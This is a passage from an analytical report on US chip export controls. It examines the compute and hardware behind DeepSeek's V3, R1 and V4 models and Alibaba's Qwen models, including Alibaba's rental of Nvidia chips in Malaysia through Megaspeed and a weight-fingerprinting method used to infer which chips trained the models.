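Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected the rule to limit Chinese buyers to the V100, a chip from 2017, because they assumed a new chip for the Chinese market would take years to design. They did not know that Nvidia could turn finished A100s into A800s by blowing tiny fuses on the chip to lower its link speed. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials said people in the government understood the problem by December 2022, but the government did not correct the rule until October 2023. In the year between the two rules, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

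### How much compute V3 took

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute allows six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For V3 this gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

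Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion in this estimate, which would bring the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about six times as much compute as V3. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens and released it in July 2024. The same formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for that model, eleven times the estimate for V3. The software developer Simon Willison found the same ratio in chip-hours, with 30.8 million for Llama and 2.788 million for V3.

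DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, and its reported figures are consistent with each other. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens at the rate Zhao and colleagues measured, 272.8 billion a day, would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. That is 96 per cent of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, which leaves 4 per cent for later stages of training. The chips ran at about 44 per cent of their peak speed, which is plausible for a run of this size. However, all these numbers come from DeepSeek. Outsiders can check the model's size, because anyone can download it, but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

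### Working within the limit

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called routed experts, and one shared expert that handles every token. A router picks eight routed experts for each token, so the model can store a great deal while using only about 5.5 per cent of its parameters at a time. Alibaba's Qwen 72B, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 394 billion operations per token although it has only about a ninth as many parameters as V3.

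This design creates a lot of traffic because the experts are on different chips, and each token's data has to travel to its eight experts and back. The H800's NVLink carries 200 gigabytes a second in each direction within a server, but each chip has only about 50 between servers. To suit this network, DeepSeek divided the experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on one server, and limited the router to four servers per token. Each token's data then crosses the slower network at most four times instead of eight, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips within each server.

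DeepSeek kept its chips working through much of the remaining delay with DualPipe, a scheduling method that staggers small batches of data so that a chip can calculate on one batch while another is in transit. But up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks handled communication instead of arithmetic. During training, DeepSeek also avoided splitting individual multiplications across several chips, a common technique that relies on fast NVLink.

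DeepSeek saved more memory and computing time by doing arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and run about twice as fast on Hopper chips. Rounding errors can build up over billions of additions, so DeepSeek accumulated the sums at higher precision. It also gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, so that one very large value would not reduce the precision of all the others. In tests on two smaller models, the loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25 per cent.

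Finally, DeepSeek compressed the model's attention memory, the stored data about every earlier token in a text that a language model uses to produce each new one. V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The compression helps mainly with inference.

Of these techniques, only the limit on routing and the overlapping compensate for the H800's slow links. The mixture of experts, the 8-bit arithmetic and the compressed memory save compute or memory on any chip, so a developer with plenty of H100s would want them too. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang traced the compressed memory to a young researcher who had studied how attention methods were evolving and thought of an alternative. But he also said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models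 from limited resources.

DeepSeek's engineering did not make up for all the limits of its hardware. The company designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" it deployed just over two thousand. They also calculate that communication between servers would limit V3 to 67 tokens a second for a single user, while a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips could in theory reach about 1,200. The difference matters more for reasoning models, which may generate thousands of tokens before they answer.

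### R1's reinforcement learning

R1 is such a reasoning model, and DeepSeek built it from V3's base model. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer by fixed rules. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, for example, or runs code against tests.
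3. Each answer gets an advantage A = (r − m) / s, where r is its score, m is the average score of the 16 answers and s is their standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. An older method, PPO, usually needs a second network of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. Leaving out that network saves memory and compute.

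DeepSeek first applied this method to the base model without any worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

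The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's o1. R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on AIME (79.8 per cent to 79.2) and a software engineering test (49.2 to 48.9), but lower on graduate-level science (71.5 to 75.7) and short factual questions (30.1 to 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

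According to the same supplement, DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and used another 5,000 chip-hours to create data. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of what V3 took, and would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude preparatory experiments on A100s with a smaller model.

R1 was cheap partly because of its timing. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong base model could catch up. This may explain why R1 has the shortest lag in the previous section's table.

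### What the $5.6 million covers

V3's reported training cost of $5.576 million shook the stock market. DeepSeek estimated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It covers only the training of the final model and leaves out salaries, data and hundreds of earlier experiments. CSIS notes that DeepSeek's paper was clear about what the figure included.

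| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 million | Turning V3's base model into R1 | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 |
| $5.6 million | Training V3 | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 |
| About $40 million | Buying 2,048 chips | $20,000 a chip, implied by Amodei's figures |
| $1.63 billion | Servers for the whole company and its parent | SemiAnalysis estimate |

V3's $5.6 million covers one training run, so a fair comparison is with the cost of training a single American model rather than with the billions in American companies' entire research budgets. Amodei put the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", which would be very roughly four to nine times V3's cost. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News, but it's unclear from his phrase what that included.

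### How many chips DeepSeek had

The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Hopper chips: at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It estimated that they also had 10,000 A100s. ChinaTalk gives the same Hopper total as the best guess of Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, and Amodei repeated it while warning that it might not be true, so all three sources rely on one estimate. If it is right, V3's cluster was about 4 per cent of the company's Hopper chips, and four-fifths of those chips were models that Nvidia had been able to sell to China legally. Nvidia could never legally sell H100s there. An estimate this large is hard to reconcile with the engineers' remark about regulatory constraints, unless most of the chips came later, were in other clusters or were unsuitable for training.

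US officials suspected DeepSeek of having H100s, and some Chinese news reports said it had trained R1 on them. DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide this. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia backed DeepSeek's account and said the H800s had arrived before the restrictions took effect, though Nvidia had an interest in showing that its sales were legal. The South China Morning Post also reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s before the 2023 ban. The best evidence for DeepSeek's account is V3's design. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that much of the engineering makes sense only for chips with slow links, and a company with enough H100s would have had little reason to do it. This supports the claim about V3's training but can't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company.

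### The argument over January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's American store and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had come close to the best American models with chips that Washington had meant to be inadequate. Some went further and said the controls had helped China. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, called China's efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions. Jin and colleagues offer some support for this view. They found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards areas such as model compression and efficient inference, relative to American research. The timing fits but doesn't show that the controls caused the shift. CSIS objects that American companies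 were pursuing the same savings, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficient computing before any controls existed.

Amodei denied that V3 was a surprise. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about half as far along the cost curve as the leading American models. A model of V3's quality should then cost about eight times less than American models from a year earlier, and he thought DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". Amodei sells competing models and campaigns for tighter controls, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the Claude figure behind this comparison. V3 looks more impressive against Meta's published figures. At a fourfold annual fall, the compute needed would drop by less than half in the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and V3, but V3 used eleven times less compute than Llama and performed at least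 as well. Part of that difference comes from Meta's choice of a design that uses every parameter for every token, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's achievement.

DeepSeek may also have saved compute by learning from American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs of distillation, and CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, because DeepSeek's models at first often identified themselves as ChatGPT. DeepSeek says in its *Nature* supplement that it added no synthetic data on purpose, but that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which could also explain the evidence. In either case, V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations may understate what a developer would need without earlier models to learn from.

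Defenders of the controls answered that DeepSeek had trained on chips shipped before the ban. Amodei dated V3's training to November and December 2024, more than a year after the United States stopped H800 sales, but thought the chips had probably shipped before the ban. On this view, V3 resulted from the loophole in the 2022 rule, and closing it would have a visible effect only when developers needed far larger numbers of next-generation chips.

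Liang's own remarks support the defenders' view that chips mattered. In the July 2024 interview, months before V3 made the company famous, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The remark did not flatter Chinese self-reliance. People often cite another of his statements, that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute for the same result, as evidence of the damage. CSIS reads this as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. In ChinaTalk's translation, however, Liang attributes a factor of two to model structure and training methods and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. More chips could offset this gap in know-how, but the controls had not caused it.

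DeepSeek also showed signs of a chip shortage after R1's release. It suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve the demand.

The defenders' argument was also a prediction, which the record since then only partly supports. In Epoch's data, later Chinese models generally lagged further behind at release than R1 had, but the lag did not keep growing up to July 2026. R1's lag was also short partly because reasoning models were new, so the controls cannot explain the whole increase.

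A supplier club would have little chance of preventing a training run of V3's size. DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips for about two months, and it could still use them more than a year after the ban. Amodei concedes that the controls were never designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and argues that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but not $100 billion. A club could hope to stop only runs that need many times more chips, and only once the stockpiles from before the ban had become too small or too old to supply them.

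## Qwen: Alibaba's models and chips rented abroad

Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models, has more ways of getting compute than a start-up like DeepSeek. It runs one of China's largest clouds, which supplies chips to other developers such as Moonshot. Its subsidiary T-Head designs AI chips. It can also commit billions of dollars to data centres outside China, where it can use chips that it could not legally import into China.

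### How much compute the Qwen models took

The best documented of the large Qwen models is Qwen3-235B-A22B. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Like DeepSeek V3 it is a mixture of experts, with a router that picks eight of 128 experts for each token. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. The formula used above for V3, six operations per active parameter per token, gives

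6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 45 per cent more than V3 took. Alibaba used 2.4 times as many tokens as DeepSeek, which makes training longer, but fewer active parameters, which makes the finished model cheaper to run. In the Qwen Team's own tests, the base model beat V3's on 14 of 15 benchmarks.

Training the whole Qwen3 family took much more computation than training the flagship alone. Alibaba trained eight models on the same 36 trillion tokens. Six are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. The largest dense model has only 32 billion parameters, but training it took 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the flagship took. All eight models took about 1.8 × 10²⁵, close to Belfield's figure for GPT-4. That total excludes the operations older Qwen models performed to extract text from scanned documents and to write trillions of tokens of textbooks,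 questions and code for the training data.

The 2026 flagships are larger. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, according to Quartz. Assuming Alibaba again used 36 trillion tokens, training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times as many as for Qwen3-235B. Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November, also with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba kept that model's weights closed, as it had in May with Qwen3.7-Max, which *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* ranked first among Chinese models. The company still releases the weights of smaller models, most recently one with 35 billion parameters, according to *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026).

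Alibaba discloses far less about its hardware than DeepSeek did. The Qwen Team describes Qwen3's architecture and pre-training without giving the chip type, cluster size or number of chip-hours. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for its H800s, Qwen3-235B would have needed about 3.9 million chip-hours, or 2,048 chips for about 11 weeks. That many chips could have come from an old stockpile, legal purchases or a data centre abroad, so the size of the run doesn't show which source Alibaba used.

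### Alibaba's own chips

At its cloud conference in September 2026, Alibaba presented T-Head's chips and Qwen as products that improve each other. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 adapted the software that runs a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, to a new T-Head GPU it had never encountered, and raised throughput by 96 per cent. In another project, it redesigned a bus module, which moves data around a chip, and cut the module's area by 42 per cent and its power use by 59.5 per cent. The redesign took more than 60 hours and over 10,000 calls to design tools.

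The vendor made these claims at its own conference. They concern inference and one component, so they are not evidence that T-Head chips can train a flagship model. T-Head has no factories, and the controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit what Chinese manufacturers can make for it.

Alibaba's need for chips will probably grow quickly. It plans to expand later models, including Qwen5, to 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Training them would take two to four times the compute of Qwen3.8-Max if the share of active parameters and the number of tokens stayed the same. But Alibaba says the architecture it introduced with Qwen3.8-Flash cuts training costs by almost 90 per cent. If that held for the largest models, it would more than offset the increase.

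### How renting works

Alibaba's best-known supplier abroad is Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, summarises a *New York Times* investigation that describes the arrangement:

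1. Alibaba commits to being a customer of a regional operator such as Megaspeed.
2. The operator uses that commitment to raise money and buys Nvidia chips, which it then owns.
3. It installs them in a data centre that belongs to another company, which provides the building, power and cooling.
4. Alibaba and its own cloud customers use the chips remotely. Data and programs go in, and results or trained parameters come out.

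Five people told the *Times* that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in this way at a Johor data centre built by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. YTL Power denied helping China to obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). The denial is consistent with the five people's account, since Alibaba could have used the chips while they stayed in Johor.

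Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad lawfully because the controls covered where a chip was shipped and who bought it. Nvidia could not ship a Blackwell chip to China or to a Chinese company abroad, but it could generally ship one to a Singaporean company in Malaysia without a licence. If an engineer in Hangzhou then used that chip over a network, the rules did not count this as an export. As late as April 2026, Thairath Online described renting chips to Chinese companies for use outside China as permitted. The Decoder reported that Nvidia, which profits from the sales, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the rules by design "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries". A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large rentals of this kind, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown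 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The operator's nationality therefore mattered more than the location of the chips. Alibaba opened two of its own data centres in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026), but Nvidia could not legally ship Blackwell chips to Alibaba there without a licence. In November Alibaba opened a third Johor site, and ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) says the company now aims to replace foreign AI chips.

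It is less clear whether Megaspeed was an independent buyer. US rules from 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips that other companies acquired on behalf of Chinese ones. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes corporate records showing that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex would have a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations. Aolani, an operator that serves ByteDance, says its customers neither own its chips nor have claims over them.

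In May 2026, the American firm Culper Research alleged that Alibaba had provided billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain from the allegation. Reuters separately reported that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other operators about $4.2 billion up front for the use of chips in the region.

### How large the rentals were

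The most detailed evidence comes from 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed. They total $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The total overstates actual purchases because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries. Reuters said in a companion piece, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), that it could not establish which deals went through or who used the chips.

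Some entries for Apex match Speedmatrix's hardware orders closely enough to suggest that they cover the same machines. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 modules with GB300 Blackwell chips for $804 million. A separate agreement worth $1.1 billion gave Apex another 44,820 petaflops of capacity by the end of February 2026 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Divided among 249 modules, that is exactly 180 petaflops each, the speed of a rack of 72 GB300 chips on 16-bit numbers. In total, 249 such racks hold about 17,900 chips. Speedmatrix also ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and Apex signed an agreement for 2,248 computing modules. At the usual eight chips per server, those servers hold about 18,000 more chips.

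If Speedmatrix installed the GB300 racks and Alibaba used them for training, they would have been enough to train a flagship model. Running at 44 per cent of peak speed, as DeepSeek's chips did for V3, the racks could complete the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations assumed above for Qwen3.8-Max in about 12 days.

Megaspeed imported 136,000 GPUs in total into Malaysia and Indonesia, more than half of them Blackwell, according to customs records cited by Crypto News Navigator. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026).

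| Arrangement | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All Megaspeed imports, 2023 to late 2025 | 136,000 GPUs, at least $4.6 billion | Customs records |
| Apex deposits with Megaspeed, March 2025 | 615 and 440 systems, $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion | Megaspeed records; delivery unconfirmed |
| Extra capacity for Apex, due February 2026 | 44,820 petaflops (about 17,900 chips), $1.1 billion | Megaspeed records; chip count inferred |
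| ByteDance through Aolani, 2026 | About 36,000 B200 chips, over $2.5 billion | *Wall Street Journal*; planned deployment |

The rows can't be added together, because the import figure probably includes chips from the Apex deals. But the quantities are large compared with what China imported legally. According to Reuters' source, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s by early November 2026.

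It is also uncertain how much of Megaspeed's hardware served Alibaba. In *MegaSpeed*, a review for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel call Alibaba the primary customer and say they could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service to test. This lack of access would fit a company that built for a few large tenants.

Megaspeed's imports also do not show how many chips stayed where it had declared them. The customs records list more chips than Megaspeed's known data centres appear to hold, and two people told the *Times* that smugglers had sometimes taken chips meant for such sites into China. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports a separate case, in which US officials suspect a Thai company of helping to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China, with Alibaba among the final customers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba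 says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Unlike renting, smuggling was illegal throughout, so estimates of rented compute should exclude any chips that went to China.

Chinese companies used rented chips to build models as well as to serve users. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. However, the Megaspeed records do not link any chip to a particular Qwen model, and Alibaba may have used much of the capacity for its cloud customers.

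If Alibaba did train Qwen abroad, the extra compute was not enough for it to catch up. Qwen3.7-Max came out five to six months behind the American frontier on Epoch's index, and Moonshot, a much smaller company, did slightly better two months later with Kimi K3.

### What rental means for a supplier club

Renting chips abroad weakens the way a chip ban is supposed to turn delay into exclusion. In March 2025, when Nvidia could legally sell China only far weaker chips, Apex was paying deposits for Blackwell systems. A company that can rent the newest chips avoids that limit, and its compute can grow with the frontier as long as it can pay and find a host.

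A supplier club that monitors only shipments would miss this. The location checks that Belfield proposes to build into chips would show every rented chip in Johor to be where its owner had declared it. To keep an excluded state from using the chips, the club also has to know who the operators' customers are, which requires cooperation from the states that host the data centres. Malaysia and Singapore were not among the 18 partner countries in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's cap on computing power would have limited how much operators there could rent out, but Washington never enforced it.

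Host states could lose a lot by alienating either China or the United States. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and some of the projects depend on Chinese demand. But the data centres also depend on American chips. Banking executives said that by mid-November, with tighter US controls looming, lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

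American pressure got results quickly. On 23 November the United States put Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on its trade blacklist. The next day Malaysia said it would advise all data-centre operators not to host or serve them (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). By 3 December the operator DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*). Similar American pressure in 2024 forced G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in Chinese companies to keep its access to Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder.

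Malaysia's advice covers only seven named companies, though, so Chinese customers could turn to an unlisted operator. To stop that, host states would have to check who owns and finances every large tenant, and keep checking even when they lose business as a result.

A host state or operator can cut off access to rented chips at any time, which gives the club an advantage it doesn't have with chips it has sold. But a cutoff only prevents future training runs, because a Chinese company can copy a finished model home over the network.

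## DeepSeek V4: a model whose training chips are disputed

The records on Alibaba show where many chips went, but not which models they trained. Anyone can download and examine DeepSeek V4, but its technical report does not name the chips that trained it, and published accounts of which chips were used contradict one another.

### The April 2026 release

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two versions on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both are open-weight models under the permissive MIT licence. Willison thought Pro was the largest open-weight model yet (*DeepSeek V4*, 2026). DeepSeek also published the weights of an updated Pro in August (Willison, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, 2026).

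At launch, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, according to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei-powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 and GPT-5.4 cost $30, seven to nine times as much, according to Tom's Hardware. But DeepSeek admitted that it initially lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers, Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

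DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places V4-Pro's reasoning slightly below that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concludes that it trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI estimated a gap of about eight months.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The formula used above for V3 gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about three times the figure for V3. At V3's efficiency, the run would take 7.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have needed more than five months, but the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and its parent could have finished it in about five weeks. A few thousand Blackwell chips would also have been enough, so the size of the run doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used.

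### Conflicting accounts of the chips

The claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips predates the model's release. In December 2025 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwells smuggled into China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* says the report relied on six sources and involved "several thousand" chips.

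In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim to Reuters, saying that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to the version in Arab News. The official may have wanted to influence the administration's pending decision on whether DeepSeek could buy H200s, which the version in Deccan Herald mentions. According to Firstpost, the official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips and perhaps to credit Huawei instead. That prediction makes the claim hard to refute, because a denial by DeepSeek would look like confirmation.

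According to a Reuters report summarised in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei said hours after the release that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Huawei claimed no more than that, though it sells Ascend chips and would gain from a larger claim. By the formula above, training all of V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the total for the two models.

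Tom's Hardware went much further, writing that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely because DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips. No published evidence supports this claim, and Quartz (2026) reported that how much of V4's training used Huawei's chips and how much used Nvidia's was unknown.

According to another account, DeepSeek said it had used a mixture of H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to train V4, but there is no such statement in its release announcement or technical report. The mixture is plausible, but DeepSeek could own both chips legally, so it would have good reason to name them whatever it had used.

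DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gave the type and number of chips used in training, and the hours. The V4 report omits these details, which McGuire finds notable. DeepSeek may have wanted to hide smuggled chips. Or it may have wanted to avoid naming Nvidia hardware, even hardware it had bought legally, because Beijing had reportedly directed it to optimise V4 for Huawei chips.

### Why "optimised for Ascend" refers to inference

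The technical report mentions Ascend chips only in a passage about running a mixture of experts across many chips. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups so that a chip can calculate with one group while the data for the next is in transit. It tested this method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference, and up to 1.96 times in cases such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. None of these figures is for pre-training, the first and largest stage.

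eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), on a Chinese government site, presents the same test as a milestone on the way out of dependence on Nvidia. Readers could easily take "tuned for domestic chips" to mean that domestic chips had trained the model.

The report's passages on training suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. The backward pass, the step that calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, is needed only in training. DeepSeek's explanation of how it made this step repeatable refers to streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's name for the processing blocks on its chips. This doesn't reveal whether the chips were Hoppers or Blackwells, or whether DeepSeek also used Ascend chips.

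Later reports are also consistent with a limited role for Huawei. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Ascend chips had handled post-training for a V4 model, but that Chinese chips still struggled with training in general. In November, Li (2026) described in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* a plan to make Ascend the main training hardware for the next model, extending the partnership from inference to full training. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to unnamed industry sources cited in a Chinese newspaper. If the plan is real, DeepSeek probably did not train V4 entirely on Ascend chips.

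### Traces of Blackwell in V4's weights

The best technical evidence appeared on 12 November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The method depends on how a computer prepares a model for training:

1. The developer's software fills the model with random-looking numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed.
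2. A GPU produces these numbers in many parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processing blocks the chip has. An H800 has 132, a B200 or B300 has 148, and a GB200 or GB300 has 152. The same seed therefore gives a different arrangement of numbers on each type.
3. Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of the original ones. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement and looked for the one that best matched the finished model.

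V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 blocks, and V4-Pro matched one with 152. In a search of this size, chance alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above the average. For the six Chinese models that Unemployment Labs linked to Blackwell, the best matches were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The newest Alibaba and Z.ai models for which it produced a result matched Hopper, so it does not link every model to Blackwell.

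The trace shows which chip generated the starting numbers, a tiny part of the work. DeepSeek could have generated them on a Blackwell and then trained V4 on something else, though it would have had little obvious reason to. The researchers reproduced Flash's trace on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out specially configured AMD hardware for that model. For Pro, they consider AMD very unlikely. According to Owen's *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (2026), their leader, Will DePue, used to work at OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek. But the weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the search, while nobody can check the official's statement that way.

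V4's design offers a weaker clue about its training chips. V3 sent each token to at most four servers to reduce traffic over the H800's slow links, and DeepSeek dropped that limit for V4. It calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can keep up with 6.1 trillion operations a second. At 50 gigabytes a second between servers, an H800's links could keep up with about 305 trillion, only 15 per cent of the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Chips with faster links would suit V4 better. However, no chip runs at its peak throughout, and DeepSeek says it also redesigned how it divides the work.

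DeepSeek therefore probably had Blackwells, but not necessarily in China. It could have rented them abroad, as Alibaba apparently did. Such rentals were generally lawful at the time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that US officials also worry that Chinese companies bought such chips through overseas subsidiaries. The claim that DeepSeek's chips were in China still depends on unnamed sources.

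### How many chips smugglers bring in

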